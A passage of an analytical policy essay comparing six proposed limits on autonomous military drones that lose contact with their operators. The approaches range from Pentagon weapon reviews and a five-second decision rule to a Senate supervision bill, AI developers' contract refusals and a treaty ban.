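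The UN Secretary-General's *A New Agenda for Peace* called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and can't comply with the law of armed conflict, and regulate the rest. A jammed drone operates without oversight, at least for a while. The prohibition would cover it only if limits set before launch don't count as human control and the drone can't comply with that law without help.

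The United States and China have made statements on human control outside the UN talks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

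Neither wording settles what is allowed without a communications link. A government could claim that a human was involved because an officer ordered the launch. "Always under human control" sounds stricter, but a government could claim to meet it by counting limits set in advance as control. The statements are a useful sign that both leaders see a shared danger, and they give negotiators something to build on, but they don't yet specify when a commander on either side should hold fire.

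### Six proposed limits

People who want to change or keep the present rules have proposed at least six approaches. Each is described below by what it would probably mean for two drones that have lost contact with their operators: one homing in on a target that a person chose, and one still searching that would have to select a target without human input.

| Approach | Drone with a chosen target | Drone choosing its own target |
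|---|---|---|
| Rapid fielding under existing review | May continue | May attack if officials approved it for this |
| Low-risk uses first | May continue if few civilians are near | May search; may attack only in empty areas, if at all |
| Five-second decision window | May continue | Needs a commander's waiver |
| Required human supervisor | Depends on the wording | Must hold fire if supervision has to be live |
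| Developers' refusal | Usually unaffected | Can't use that developer's model |
| Treaty ban | Probably may continue | Must hold fire |

### Fielding quickly or starting small

The Pentagon is fielding systems quickly and relying on a review of each weapon. Officials can consider a weapon's task, its test record and the jamming it will face, which a single rule for all weapons can't do. Supporters also point out that delays lead to soldiers' deaths. This approach gives drones the most freedom once contact is lost, because a drone that has passed its review can do whatever the approval covers.

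The review's weakness is that it depends heavily on officials whose decisions are mostly secret, and a commander who launches a drone into jamming has to trust those decisions as well as the drone. The officials need good test evidence, but the testing office has lost much of its staff. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

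A more cautious course is to start with tasks that are non-lethal or far from civilians, where errors do less harm. In the earlier launch model, the threshold for an unsupervised machine falls from 95 to 33 per cent when the harm of an error drops from 20 times the benefit of a success to half of it. GovAI expects militaries to field less robust systems in such tasks first. The present directive is already less strict about some of them, since it does not cover unarmed vehicles and exempts non-lethal attacks on equipment from senior review.

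This is the easiest limit to keep when the link is cut. A scout that loses contact can finish its search and fly home, and the worst result is usually a lost aircraft or a false report. But a false report can lead to a deadly attack later, so someone needs to check the scout's reports before acting on them. People may also enter an area that was empty, so any permission to attack there needs a time limit.

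The main drawback of starting small is military. It leaves the mobile launcher deep behind air defences alone for now, because the launcher is not a low-risk target, even though other methods cannot easily reach it. That is reasonable while the evidence on target recognition is so limited, but it would be harder to defend if the launcher were firing on a city.

### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group bases this figure on studies of how quickly people come to understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People need about three seconds to form even a basic understanding, which keeps improving until about seven seconds. The group presents five seconds as a bare minimum and says that operators also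 need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

The proposal would exempt defences that must react at once, and a commander could waive the rule for a mission that required it, as long as Congress received notice. ARI wants commanders to have to justify leaving a human out of a fast-moving attack, whereas today an official may have to justify keeping one in.

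A five-second minimum would probably achieve little by itself. ARI argues that operators can't properly consider and override a recommendation in engagements of ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five. It says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had that little time, but the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. If so, the case counts even more against the proposal, because the crew had 12 times the minimum and still made the wrong decision, more for lack of information than lack of time.

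The rule would change little for a drone that is homing in on a chosen target. The drone is semi-autonomous, and its operator can take the five seconds before the link fails. If the operator first sees the target from 500 metres away, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about seven seconds to reach the edge of a jammer with a range of 300 metres, which is just enough time. At 150 kilometres an hour, it takes under five seconds, so the operator would have to find the target from further away.

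A countdown would be pointless for a drone that chooses its own target out of contact, because nobody could use it to intervene. The rule makes sense only if it requires a person to have the chance to decide. On that reading, the drone could attack only if the commander had issued a waiver before launch. The waiver would create a record and make an officer responsible. But if commanders expect jamming on most missions, waivers could become routine, and notifying Congress would not by itself stop a launch.

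ARI's other proposal may help more when a machine is out of contact. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, a company would have to show that its system meets standards, including those for reliability and oversight, and supply a "model card" describing the system. The card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system was tested, its known failures, and the uses for which it was not certified. A commander could then see before launch whether the drone had been tested under similar jamming. The card would go out of date as the enemy changed tactics, so someone would have to keep testing the system and updating the card.

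### Requiring a supervisor

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write stronger requirements for human supervision into law. According to Liang, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and have fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control. The Pentagon would also have to keep records of how each system selected its targets. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

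A supervisor can catch errors, and supervision keeps someone answerable for the attack. All of these safeguards except the records need a connection, so the law's effect when the link is cut would depend on its exact wording. If the law only required a weapon to be built with these safeguards, a drone could comply on the ground and then lose all but the records in flight. If it required a supervisor throughout an attack, a jammed drone would have to hold fire. A very strict version could forbid terminal guidance and ordinary homing missiles, which nobody supervises after launch.

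A workable rule could require live human supervision when a target is chosen, but not during the final approach. A drone could then continue towards a chosen target despite jamming, but one still searching could not attack after losing its link. The enemy could protect a launcher by jamming, as under any rule that makes a weapon hold fire, but could not use jamming to make the drone attack a village on its own judgement.

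The committee's text would also create a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These reports could begin to give an idea of how many errors people stop in time, which accident records do not show. A drone that destroys itself while out of contact would add little to the collection. The bill's only outright ban is on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and it would apply whether or not a link was working.

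Liang describes the proposals' route to final passage in Congress as uncertain. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account, and would leave it more of the decisions.

### Developers who refuse

AI developers can also set limits in their contracts. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against a leading US technology company.

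A developer has a good reason to refuse if it knows that its model isn't reliable enough for the task, since it has usually tested the model more than the buyer has. The argument against refusal is that the decision belongs to an elected government, which, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. Commanders also can't plan to use a tool that its supplier might withdraw in the middle of a war. The White House memorandum adopts this second view and orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

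A supplier's refusal currently has little practical effect on a jammed drone, because losing the link usually cuts the drone off from the most capable models whatever the contract says. The onboard target-recognition software is usually smaller and often comes from another supplier. A refusal has more effect on planning before launch, but Anthropic's refusal covered weapons that operate without a human, not targeting in general. According to ARI, Claude was reportedly part of the Maven software that helped choose targets in the war with Iran.

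A refusal also binds only the company that makes it. The memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers and to adapt open-source ones, so the military has alternatives. If every leading developer refused, the Pentagon might have to use weaker models, which could make an autonomous weapon less reliable without preventing anyone from building it.

### A treaty ban

Supporters of a ban want to stop machines from choosing whom to kill without human control. Unlike national rules, a treaty could ease the fear that an enemy will gain by having no such limits. If both sides agreed that a drone must hold fire when it loses its link and has no approved target, each would give up less by obeying than if it alone were bound.

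Checking that they do is difficult. A drone's settings may determine whether it waits for approval or attacks without it, and an inspector who examined it before a war could not be sure which setting its crew would use. Evidence from the battlefield can be just as unclear. A 2021 UN report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya without a data connection to its operator against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Just Security reports that some analysts concluded the drone had been fully autonomous, but that its maker, STM, disputes this. The missing connection doesn't prove that the drone chose its own targets, because an operator could have chosen them before the connection ended.

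The treaty would also be under the most strain during jamming, when it mattered most. A country losing its drones to jammers could change a setting overnight, and its enemy might never prove it. Records stored on a drone could help prove a violation if the drone survived or someone recovered the wreck. Otherwise, compliance would depend on each side's fear of being caught and its own interest in not releasing a weapon it couldn't stop.
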